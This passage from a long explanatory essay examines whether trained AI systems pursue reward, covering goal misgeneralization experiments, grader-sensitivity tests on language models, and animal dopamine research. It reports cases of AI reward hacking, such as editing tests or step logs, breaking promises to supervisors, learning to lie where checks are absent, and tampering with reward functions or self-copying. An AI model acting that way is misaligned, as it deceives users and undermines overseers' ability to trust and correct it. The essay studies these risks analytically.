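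His argument has limits, several of which he states himself. He expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and he later restricted the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. He also hadn't analysed systems that begin as language models. Those systems are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have a tendency to reason about reward that further training could strengthen.

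### Agents that plan for reward

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Turner describes arguing with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk in which he understood Bengio to claim that trained systems maximise reward by default. One commenter suspected Bengio meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is true but doesn't settle what the policy pursues. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* broadly accepts Turner's claims but narrows them. As its title suggests, the people building a system may be optimising reward even if the system isn't.

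A more substantial objection is that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, an argument that *When is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to the writer Gwern. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward.

Suppose a planning version of the fitness assistant predicts 2,000 steps if it suggests a walk and 5,000 if it asks the user to shake her wrist in front of the television. It will choose the wrist-shaking the first time it considers that option. An assistant trained only by the update above would have to suggest wrist-shaking by chance before training could make the suggestion more likely. The planning agent chooses directly on the basis of predicted reward, so it makes sense to say that it pursues reward as its model represents it.

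The reward an agent predicts can differ from the reward the designer's formula would give. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* considers agents that judge plans with a learned value function, which the reward function corrects only after the agent has carried out a plan. If the plan is to copy itself to another computer or edit the reward function, the correction comes too late.

### Motives that fit the same record

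If the fitness assistant raised its users' step counts in training mostly through outdoor walks at lunchtime, at least four explanations of what it learned fit the training record, and they predict different behaviour in other situations.

| What the assistant pursues | On an icy day, when the gym would be safer | If it can edit the step log |
|---|---|---|
| The user's fitness | Suggests the gym | Leaves the log alone |
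| Walks outdoors at noon | Suggests a walk | Leaves the log alone |
| Reward | Suggests whatever it expects to raise the count | Adds steps |
| Nothing stable | Depends on details such as the wording of a prompt | Depends on similar details |

Anyone who wants to tell these apart needs a situation in which they disagree.

A single situation of this kind may not be enough, because an assistant that pursues reward might leave the log alone if it expects somebody to check it and penalise tampering. A tester could change what the assistant believes about the checks, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. The tester could also look inside the system, but it is hard to know whether a signal found there is a prediction or a goal.

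### Coins, mazes and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the coin experiment. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only points available. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few of them.

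In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it for the tests, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually went past the coin to the end. Unlike reward hacking, this behaviour scored badly on the reward the designers had used.

Measuring the failure takes some care, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels. A simple program that moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.5%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Without this comparison, someone might have concluded that the agent was looking for coins and often failing.

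Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was pursuing instead. It had two learned parts, a policy that chose its moves and a value function that predicted its return. On 950 images from the game, the predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, but it would have stopped there if the policy had been aiming for the place with the highest predicted value.

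The value function had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall rather than the coin, while the policy had learned to move right regardless of the coin. There may therefore be no single goal that describes the whole system.

In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the designer might have meant either choice to be correct.

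A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It treated collecting keys, which was only a means to reward, as an end, much like the assistant that kept Alice at the airport.

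Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn a substitute goal like this when it correlates with reward in training and is easier to learn than the intended goal. The substitute may be simpler to recognise, like the edge of the screen, or come up more often, like the keys. To pursue it in new situations, the agent also needs training varied enough to make it competent there, because otherwise it will fail to do anything sensible.

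More varied training can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing it anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it in other parts too. Mazes needed more variation. An agent trained to find cheese in one corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position in training varied over quite a large area.

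In each case the designers already knew which feature to vary. Armstrong and colleagues tried to have the agent discover the ambiguity itself. Their agent recorded images from 50 new levels, without reward, and formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, either reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between images that represented the hypotheses, and the agent trained on the chosen one. It got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. A version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

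This is a promising use of very little feedback. However, the method belongs to the researchers' company, and they tested it on one game in which the two hypotheses were easy to show in pictures. Honesty and the appearance of honesty would be harder to distinguish that way.

### What changes when the grader changes

Language models allow another kind of test, because testers can tell them what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that described the grader's preferences in opposite ways. They then put the copies in the same situation. If the model ignores the grader's preferences, the copies should behave alike.

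The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a capabilities-focused training run. In one situation, the model could keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The model's written reasoning often made this choice explicit.

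This is much stronger evidence of reward-seeking than an agent cheating on a test, because the copies differed only in what the documents said about the grader. An agent that cheats may only be repeating a trick that worked before. But a model might also behave this way if it treated the grader's preferences as the best available evidence of what its developers want, and followed the grader out of something like obedience. A developer with a faulty grader would have the same problem in either case.

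It also does not show that the model is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, because in the version that rewards completing the task, the model gets the reward by doing the task. A test of his definition would have to offer reward for leaving the task undone.

Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a copy they had trained to hack its rewards. On average, the original's behaviour shifted by 33% towards whatever the grader was supposed to prefer, and the copy's by 86%. Training on hacks had made the model more responsive to graders in general, so it had learned more than a set of particular exploits.

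### How hacking can spread

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reward hacking generalises widely. A possible reason is that each training update strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded answer likely, and several tendencies can contribute to one answer. If a model changes a test so that its code passes, this may come from a narrow habit of editing test files, a tendency to look for whatever the grader checks, or a general willingness to act against the user's wishes. The reward strengthens each tendency to the extent that it contributed. The habit of editing test files would show up only in programming, but a willingness to act against the user's wishes could affect the model's behaviour almost anywhere.

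The training prompt can matter as much as the reward. If the prompt forbids changing the tests and the model changes them anyway, rewarding the answer strengthens a tendency to disregard instructions. If the prompt allows this, the same answer is consistent with following instructions, and the reward does less to strengthen the tendency to disregard them. The policy-gradient update uses the slope of ln π(y|x), which depends on the prompt x as well as the answer y, so the same answer with the same reward can change the parameters differently.

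This kind of permission doesn't stop the hacking and may make it more common during training. It can only limit what else the model learns from hacking, and it depends on the developers knowing in advance which exploits to permit.

### Predicting reward and wanting it

Researchers have also looked for reward inside language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer would be correct. They found that the probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and they call these "value neurons". They also found a similarly small set of "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks whether a paragraph of reasoning has raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer.

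The value neurons seem to matter for reasoning. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of them in one layer at a time, the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Switching off value neurons in one of these layers also worsened the model's performance on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on its recall of facts.

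Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The neurons they chose may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity, and switching those off could damage the model for reasons unrelated to reward. The predictions were also only modestly accurate when the model had read a question but not begun to answer. Between a question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the value neurons' score was higher for the first 67% of the time, on average over eight comparisons. Predictions based on question length were right 62% of the time.

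Even a perfect prediction of reward wouldn't show that the model pursues reward. A student can know that she will probably fail an exam and still refuse to cheat. In these experiments the reward is a correct answer, so the neurons may represent confidence in the answer, which would be useful to a system with almost any goal. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy by using the dopamine neurons to choose between possible next paragraphs, but a separate program made those choices. To test whether the model seeks reward, researchers could alter the prediction for one option, such as breaking a promise, and see whether the model becomes more likely to choose it.

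### When reasoning about reward pays

*Physics of RL* (2026) models training mathematically. It divides a system's attempts into those in which the system reasons about how it will be graded and those in which it just does the task. Both kinds can improve with practice, and practice in one environment can help in others.

A simplified version shows the main idea. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, and let these succeed with probability a and the rest with probability b. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. If p depends on one parameter in the same way as in the fitness example, training pushes that parameter by an amount proportional to

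p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

If p is 0.001, a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, the push is only about 0.0002. Nearly all the practice goes to attempts that don't involve the grader, so b may catch up with a and remove the advantage before p has grown much.

Suppose the system trains in 100 different environments, and that a tendency to reason about the grader carries over completely from each to the others. Training then reinforces that tendency 100 times as strongly as a single environment would. Skill at a particular task may carry over much less, since being good at Wordle doesn't help much with debugging. The system can therefore come to rely on reasoning about the grader before its separate skills are strong enough to compete.

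*Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the less of this reasoning a system starts with, the more environments it needs before the reasoning takes over, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. This is awkward for developers, because varied training was also the remedy in CoinRun. Variety can stop a system from relying on a coin's position, but it can also favour whatever works in every environment, which may include paying attention to the grader.

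The prediction depends on untested assumptions. Thinking about the grader has to give an advantage on average and carry over at least as well as ordinary skills do. In the model, improving at a task also does not help attempts that involve thinking about the grader, which is unrealistic. Such thinking also takes effort, as one commenter noted, so training might favour a system that simply does the task. The post recommends testing the idea on small language models in which researchers can measure these quantities, and warns against taking its details too seriously.

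It also uses "reward-seeking" more loosely than Turner uses "reward optimiser". A system counts as reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, even if reward is only a means to something else. In a comment on the post, Byrnes asked about a powerful agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent might take control of its own reward signal, force the user to exercise endlessly, or suggest sensible routines and encourage her. The reply was that even the helpful behaviour is consistent with reward-seeking. Conversely, an agent that forces her to exercise need not have reasoned about reward.

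### Too close a fit, or too loose

If training shapes a system's motives to fit the reward more and more closely, developers might stop training while the motives are still good. Byrnes describes a dilemma in which too much shaping teaches the system to exploit errors in the reward function, while too little leaves its motives dependent on which experiences it happened to have first and how it generalises from them.

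For example, suppose the fitness assistant can exaggerate the user's progress. She gives it a reward of 1 if she believes the exaggeration and −3 if she notices. At first she notices half the time, so exaggerating earns an average of (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 3) = −1, and training makes it less common. With further training, the assistant can learn that she checks claims about her steps against her watch but can't check claims about how well she slept. It then earns 1 for every exaggeration about sleep, so the further training has made it better at deceiving her.

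Byrnes thinks this problem affects every reward function that depends only on outward behaviour, because punishing lies looks the same to the system as punishing only the lies that somebody detects. He says almost all reward functions in the research literature are of this type. He expects this to lead eventually to systems that cooperate while secretly looking for chances to do serious harm. His forecast is about much more capable systems, and it assumes that further training will find the difference between lying and getting caught, and that the resulting motive will spread to other situations.

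Stopping the assistant's training early would have left it with a general reluctance to exaggerate, but only because of which exaggerations it happened to make first. If those had all been about sleep, they would all have earned a reward, and stopping then might have left it with a general tendency to exaggerate.

Small differences at the start can also grow. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how the strategies that a system tries first gain an increasing lead. Suppose a system uses one successful strategy in 6% of its attempts and another in 2%, and fails in the rest. Each success earns 1, so the average reward is 0.08. In the standard model where each strategy has its own parameter, training changes that parameter in proportion to the strategy's share of attempts multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.06 × 0.92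 = 0.055 for the first strategy and 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.018 for the second. The first strategy's parameter rises three times as fast although both earn the same reward, so its lead increases.

When doing what the user wants and pleasing the grader earn the same reward, reinforcement learning favours whichever strategy the model tries more often. The training a language model receives before reinforcement learning may therefore have a lasting effect on its motives, because it helps determine which strategies the model tries.

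Byrnes considers it too crude to stop all such learning at a fixed time. He thinks limiting particular kinds of update in particular situations could help, but he offers no general solution. Somebody would have to decide which motives were already good enough to protect, and behaviour in training is poor evidence of which ones are.

### If the metric were perfect

Suppose the fitness user had a metric that gave the correct score to anything that could happen to her. An assistant trained on it would have no scoring errors to exploit. It could still learn to send everyone outside at noon if that had always worked in training, just as the CoinRun agent learned to move right from a correct reward.

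Even with a perfect formula, the assistant might care about the number it receives rather than what the formula measures. The formula would give tampering with the log a low score, but an assistant that pursued the number would have a reason to overwrite that score with a higher one if it could. Sutton and Barto's framework assumes that the agent cannot rewrite its reward calculation, and no formula can guarantee that.

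A perfect metric would still be extremely useful. In CoinRun, the correct reward revealed the failure as soon as the coin was moved, and training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere greatly improved the agent. Developers with a perfect metric could keep testing the system in new situations and correcting the failures they found. But testing would not protect them if the system behaved differently because it recognised a test, or if its first mistake was irreversible.

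## What does reward learning in animals show about values?

Many ideas in reinforcement learning came from experiments on animals, and people now use animal learning as evidence about machines. Human brains seem to learn from a reward signal, and humans have values, so perhaps a machine with a suitable reward signal could acquire values too. Experiments support the claim about brains fairly well. The rest of the argument depends on where an animal's rewards come from and how closely what it cares about matches those rewards.

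### From conditioning to prediction errors

Psychologists once thought that an animal would learn to connect two events if they occurred together often enough. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found an exception that he called blocking. A rat first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then presents a sound together with the light before the food. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns little or nothing about the sound.

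Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains this. An animal revises its prediction in proportion to how wrong the prediction was:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward − old prediction)

If the food is worth 1 and the rat already predicts 1 when it sees the light, the error is zero, so the rat learns nothing from the sound.

This rule treats each trial as one event, so it can't represent when the food will come. In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto developed a version that makes a new prediction at every moment, covering all the rewards still to come. Their temporal-difference method learns from this error:

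error = reward + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction)

The discount γ works as it does in the return. Engineers use the method to train machines, but data on how animals learn inspired it.

### Juice and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, and rats given a drug that blocks dopamine learn more slowly to press a bar for food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys.

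In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have arrived.

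The error in the equation behaves the same way. Suppose a tone comes before juice worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

| Trial | Predicted | Received | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| After full learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After full learning, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Nothing predicts the tone, so after full learning it raises the prediction from 0 to 1 and produces an error of 1. This error corresponds to the burst that moved from the juice to the light.

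Animal behaviour had inspired the method, so its success in predicting behaviour was not very surprising. Its match with neurons was better evidence, because they had played no part in its design. The finding became very influential, though the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports that Montague recalled journals rejecting an earlier paper seven times before it was published in 1996.

The neurons responded in much the same way to apple and to juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning from such a general signal could learn to do the wrong thing, such as approach food when it is thirsty. They expect other parts of the brain to keep track of the kind of reward. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, adds that dopamine matches prediction errors most closely in conditioning tasks, and that extending this match to more complicated choices is an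 assumption.

The reward is also an input to the equation. The equation describes how a monkey could learn to predict juice, and it would apply equally well if the juice were slowly poisoning the monkey.

### Neurons that expect different amounts

In the standard account, all dopamine neurons signal the same error. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues found that neurons in mice differed in how much reward it took to excite them, as if some used a higher prediction than others. They explained this with distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

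Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises settles on a prediction of 5. If it learns three times as fast from good surprises, it settles on 7.5. A 10 exceeds that prediction by 2.5 and a 0 falls short of it by 7.5, so the faster learning from good surprises makes the upward and downward adjustments equal. If it learns three times as fast from bad surprises, it settles on 2.5. A reward of 6 is better than predicted for a neuron at 2.5 or 5, but worse than predicted for one at 7.5.

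Together, the three predictions distinguish this gamble from a guaranteed 5, which a single average can't do. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found a similar pattern in single neurons in primate cortex, though the pattern did not explain all the differences between the neurons. In a model fitted to recordings, *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* found that neurons projecting to certain brain regions consistently underestimated rewards. A brain can therefore learn more than an average from its rewards, but the rewards are still an input to the learning.

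### Learning backwards from the reward

A different theory disputes that dopamine signals a prediction error at all. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine helps animals work out what causes rewards. According to their model, called ANCCR, an animal that receives juice looks back and learns how often a tone came before it. It can then use Bayes' rule to work out how often juice follows the tone:

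P(juice after tone) = P(tone before juice) × (rate of juice) / (rate of tones)

If a tone precedes every drop of juice but there are twice as many tones as drops, the tone predicts juice half the time.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a consequence of this model in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone, with either one or ten minutes between trials. The mice with one-minute gaps learned after an average of 94 trials and those with ten-minute gaps after 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. With ten-minute gaps, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials.

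The model predicts this because the animal updates its estimate of what comes before a reward only when a reward arrives. If rewards are ten times rarer, each must count ten times as much for the estimate to cover the same stretch of the past. In ordinary temporal-difference models, the learning rate has no such link to the time between rewards.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps still learned slowly when they had only six trials a day, the same as the ten-minute group. Mice with ten-minute gaps still learned quickly when they heard other tones during the gaps. When they received chocolate milk during the gaps, they learned in 12 trials, far fewer than the roughly 27 the researchers would have expected if all rewards counted alike.

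However, the rule did not hold at gaps of an hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. The team also includes researchers who developed ANCCR. When the team scaled a temporal-difference model's learning rate to the gap, the model came fairly close to the mice's behaviour but still did not match their dopamine responses. The result is therefore clearer evidence against a learning rate unrelated to the gap than against prediction errors in general.

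Other evidence favours prediction errors. Lechen Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards between trials. These rewards weakened the original cue's effect more when they came without warning than when another cue preceded them. This makes sense if the animals were predicting rewards from cues, because a reward with its own cue doesn't make rewards more likely when no cue is present. Looking backwards from rewards to cues wouldn't explain the difference, because the original cue precedes the same share of rewards in both cases.

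*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same cue. The extra rewards with their own cue would then support the original association instead of weakening it. This could be right, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test, so the dispute remains open.

### Who specifies an animal's reward?

Schultz and colleagues note that design goals determine the rewards for an engineered system. A monkey's rewards evolved without anyone choosing them. Its ancestors left more offspring partly because their brains treated things like ripe fruit as rewarding.

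*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls such responses "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, who also wrote about the corruption of social statistics. A bitter taste stands in for natural selection by making an animal spit out a berry that might otherwise kill it. Like other proxies, taste is an imperfect proxy for danger, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. Natural selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically, and over time it has added further checks, such as learning to recognise a dangerous plant before tasting it.

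Heylighen also argues that these checks never combine into a single score. They work on different parts of an animal's life and at different timescales. But an animal that can't eat and flee at once has to choose, and Zhu mentions evidence that parts of the human brain represent different kinds of reward on a common scale. The brain may combine its evaluations for a particular choice without having a single score for everything the animal values.

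In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto used simulations to ask what rewards evolution would favour. They tried many reward functions on learning agents and measured each agent's fitness over its lifetime. One of their worlds was a version of the hungry and thirsty agent's world that Booth and colleagues later used. Fitness there depended only on eating, but the best reward functions also depended on thirst.

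Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead and must drink before it can eat. If eating earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any, drinking looks no better than wandering about, so the agent may never get to eat. If drinking also earns 0.1, the agent drinks first and then eats. An agent that could look two steps ahead wouldn't need the reward for drinking.

The best reward for a limited learner can therefore differ from the purpose that reward serves, and a gap between an animal's rewards and its reproductive success isn't necessarily a fault. But which reward is best depends on the learner and its environment. The simulations compared a limited set of rewards in simple environments, so they don't show that evolution found the best rewards for real animals.

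### Why food is worth less after dinner

Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal values the same thing differently depending on its internal state. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that reward is the amount by which something brings the body closer to its ideal condition.

In a simple version, an animal's need is the square of its distance from its ideal condition. If it is 4 units short of food, its need is 16. A meal of 2 units reduces the need to 4, so the meal is worth 12. A second meal of the same size reduces the need to zero and is worth 4. A third takes the animal 2 units past the ideal and is worth −4.

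This kind of reward is hard to exploit. An animal that starves itself until it is 4 units short, just to enjoy eating afterwards, loses 16 in reward as it gets hungry and gains 16 when it eats. If it discounts the later gain by a tenth, it ends up 1.6 worse off. It therefore has no reason to repeat the cycle, unlike a car that earns a bonus each time it returns to the same place.

Food can be worth more to an animal at some times than at others even if its reward function stays the same. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, notes that a model can treat hunger as part of the environment's state. A fixed reward function can then give eating a high reward when the animal is hungry and a low one when it is full.

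The animal still has to adjust quickly when its needs change. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain keeps a separate prediction for each type of reward. An animal that has just eaten can then give less weight to its predictions about food and go straight to water, without relearning where everything is. Vamplew and colleagues argue similarly for keeping objectives separate in artificial systems. But in *Reward Bases* the predictions are combined when the animal acts, so the model doesn't show that animals do without a common scale.

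### Electrodes, coins and sugar

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. Schultz and colleagues report that rats often choose this stimulation over food and sex, and that pathways connected to dopamine neurons are among the most effective places to stimulate.

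An artificial signal can therefore replace the things that normally produce reward, even when the animal needs them. This resembles a system that raises its score by tampering with the counter, except that here the researchers did the tampering. The rats had no reason to want the electrode before they had felt its effects, so the experiment doesn't show that animals look for ways to stimulate their own reward systems. It also doesn't show that the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

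Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for commercial displays, described a different problem in 1961. They rewarded a raccoon with food for putting coins in a box. When it had two coins, it wouldn't let go of them. It rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, much as a raccoon might handle food. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank began dropping them on the way and pushing them with their snouts, as pigs do when looking for food. These habits grew worse over time even though they delayed the animals' meals.

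This is almost the opposite of reward hacking, because the animals were losing reward. The coins had probably become so closely associated with food that they set off inborn feeding behaviour. The Brelands' animals are a good reason to doubt that a trainer can get any behaviour simply by rewarding it. They don't show that learning from reward had stopped, since the animals had presumably learned to connect the coins with food.

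Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, which Berridge treats as a sign of liking. After researchers destroyed most of the dopamine in certain parts of their brains, rats stopped looking for food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips when given sugar. Raising dopamine made rats work harder for sugar, but they didn't lick their lips more. Berridge argues that drug addicts may want a drug more and more while liking it no better.

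Lip-licking is only an outward sign of pleasure, so the experiments can't show exactly what a rat feels. They do suggest that dopamine affects how strongly an animal pursues something, as well as what it learns. *Putting desire on a budget* explains that these roles are compatible, because dopamine could both change the brain's predictions and make an animal act on the ones it already has. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, found a similar division in rats. A designer who wanted to copy an animal's "reward signal" would have to decide which of these processes to use.

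### Refusing a reward in advance

People don't always value what their brains find most rewarding, so human values aren't simply rewards. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would produce a large reward. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own rewards to fit what they want. Byrnes explains this by distinguishing the brain's reward function from its learned value function, which guides people's plans.

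Refusing a pleasurable drug doesn't quite prove that people aim at something other than reward. Suppose a drug gives 10 units of reward on the first day and takes away 1 unit on each of the next hundred days. Someone who maximised the sum of her rewards would refuse it too. A clearer test would be a drug that made her blissfully happy for life but left her with no interest in her children. Many people would also refuse that drug, and their refusal is harder to explain as a prediction of less reward.

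Byrnes classes a person's refusal to take a drug as goal misgeneralisation. The refusal seems sensible to her, but a programmer who had written her reward function would find that she wasn't pursuing it and might even change it herself. A designer who hopes a machine will develop values beyond its reward, as people do, is also hoping for a machine that could resist correction in this way.

People who become addicted don't necessarily lose their ability to plan. Gershman cites research on people who visited one doctor after another until they got a prescription, and on daily heroin users who organised their working lives around paying for the drug. He suggests that addiction takes over people's choice of goals but leaves their skill at reaching them intact.

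Brain recordings can't show whether such goals are good for the person. Zhu compares two explanations of why people start smoking. Either they are making a consistent choice about their whole lives, or cues such as the sight of a cigarette push them into mistakes. Both explanations can fit the same behaviour. Brain measurements could in principle help to tell them apart, but can't determine what counts as a good life for a smoker. Zhu applies the same reasoning to systems trained on human feedback, whose internal reward is also a computed quantity, not a measure of anybody's welfare.

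### Rewards for thoughts

People's concern for others is harder for a simple theory of reward to explain, because it often persists when nobody is watching and they have nothing to gain. Byrnes proposes that humans have inborn social drives, including one for sympathy and one for approval, that reward thoughts as well as behaviour. For example, someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment feels good at once, although only her thoughts have changed.

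Byrnes illustrates the mechanism with spiders. Genes can build a brain that reacts badly to the sight of a large spider, but they can't directly specify how it feels to know that a spider is somewhere in the room. If the sight alone were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He suggests that part of the brain learns to recognise signs of spiders, including thoughts about them, and triggers the same unpleasant reaction.

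Sympathy might work in a similar way. Inborn responses to faces and voices would train the brain to recognise other people and their feelings. This training would stop when nobody was present, but the brain would still apply what it had learned to thoughts about absent people. People would therefore not learn to disregard harm they do to an absent friend just because they never see it.

Byrnes imagines a powerful being that offers him a deal each day, which nobody else will ever find out about. On the first day, 100,000 people avoid HIV in exchange for a distant alien getting a speck of dust in its eye. By the tenth, his wife gets a bubble tea in exchange for the death of a whole planet of aliens. He would accept the first deal but refuse the last, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would be unpleasant in itself. A system that was penalised only when somebody caught it would not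 have this reason to refuse.

Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes describes his account of the brain as a sketch, and in the story of the aliens he reports his own intuition. People do sometimes get used to hurting others in small steps, so their social drives can't be completely reliable. An approval drive can also lead people to do whatever impresses their friends, including mocking a stranger's clothes.

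Explaining values by reward learning also risks accounting for any choice after the fact. Suppose a woman gives up meat after reading an argument about animal suffering, though she still loves bacon. A theorist can say that the approval she imagines outweighs the taste, but if she had kept eating meat, the theorist could have said that the taste outweighs the approval. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that when rewards are inferred from behaviour without other constraints, almost any behaviour fits some reward. To test the claim that her values came from reward learning, someone would have to specify the relevant rewards before she chose.

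### People who set their own goals

Gershman doubts that a fixed reward can explain how people choose their goals. He gives the example of a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. In one experiment, researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral on the floor. Children who had to fetch the stickers walked straight to them, but when the researchers suggested playing, most followed the spiral. Those who followed it were still pursuing a goal efficiently, but they had chosen that goal themselves.

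He proposes that people choose goals that they expect to go better than they currently predict. For each goal, the expected gain is

expected prediction error = true value − predicted value

Suppose a puzzle is worth 0.8 to someone, given how well she would actually do, but she currently predicts 0.5. The expected error is 0.3. Once she learns to predict the value correctly, the error is zero and she moves on. The error is also zero for a puzzle she knows she can't solve. She would therefore choose puzzles that are neither too easy nor too hard.

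The rule is also fairly resistant to self-deception. If someone could choose to find everything wonderful, she would soon learn to predict this, and the prediction errors would disappear.

Gershman says the theory isn't yet a practical algorithm, and that nobody has shown that dopamine causes people to choose particular goals. The theory fits hobbies better than lasting commitments. A parent doesn't lose interest in a child's safety after learning to predict it, and someone who values honesty doesn't give it up once it stops surprising her. Gershman's more general version also gives some weight to value itself, so a goal can keep part of its appeal, but this leaves open why some goals have lasting value and others don't.

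Heylighen thinks people choose goals by imagining possible futures and letting many evaluations compete, from physical fear to learned ideas of fairness. On this view, reward learning is only one source of values, because people also take values from their culture and reason about them. This description is plausible, but it is less precise than Gershman's formula and so harder to test.

### How far the comparison with evolution goes

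People compare evolution with AI training in two ways, which support different conclusions. Some, such as Turner, treat evolution as the training process and a person as the trained system. On this view, people who use contraception are pursuing something other than what selection favoured. Others, including Byrnes, treat evolution as the designer of the reward function and a person's lifetime as the training. A person who refuses a drug is then a learner who doesn't pursue reward.

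Natural selection is only roughly comparable to AI training or to a designer writing a reward. It could change only genes, which then had to build a brain that learned for itself, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that chooses the system's actions. An AI system's reward usually comes from a designer, who can write it in an afternoon and replace it the next day.

Evolution also had no intention to convey, so a couple who use contraception haven't misunderstood anyone's instructions. The example shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but it can't show how well a designer would do if she knew what she wanted, examined the result and tried again.

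Natural selection took many generations to correct flaws in what animals found rewarding, and it could correct only flaws that appeared in situations the animals encountered. If enough animals died from eating a sweet poisonous berry, the species could evolve to find it less attractive. Selection could not prepare rats for electrodes or people for refined heroin, because their ancestors never encountered them. Designers can test a system in a situation before it arises, but only if they think of that situation first.

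An animal's body also limits what it pursues. A full stomach makes more food unattractive, but a system rewarded for step count has no such built-in limit. A designer could add one by reducing the reward after 10,000 steps. It would be much harder to imitate a childhood spent depending on other people, or a life among neighbours who are about equally strong and remember who treated them badly. If Byrnes is right, human sympathy begins with responses to the faces and voices of people who are physically present, whereas a chatbot learns from text.

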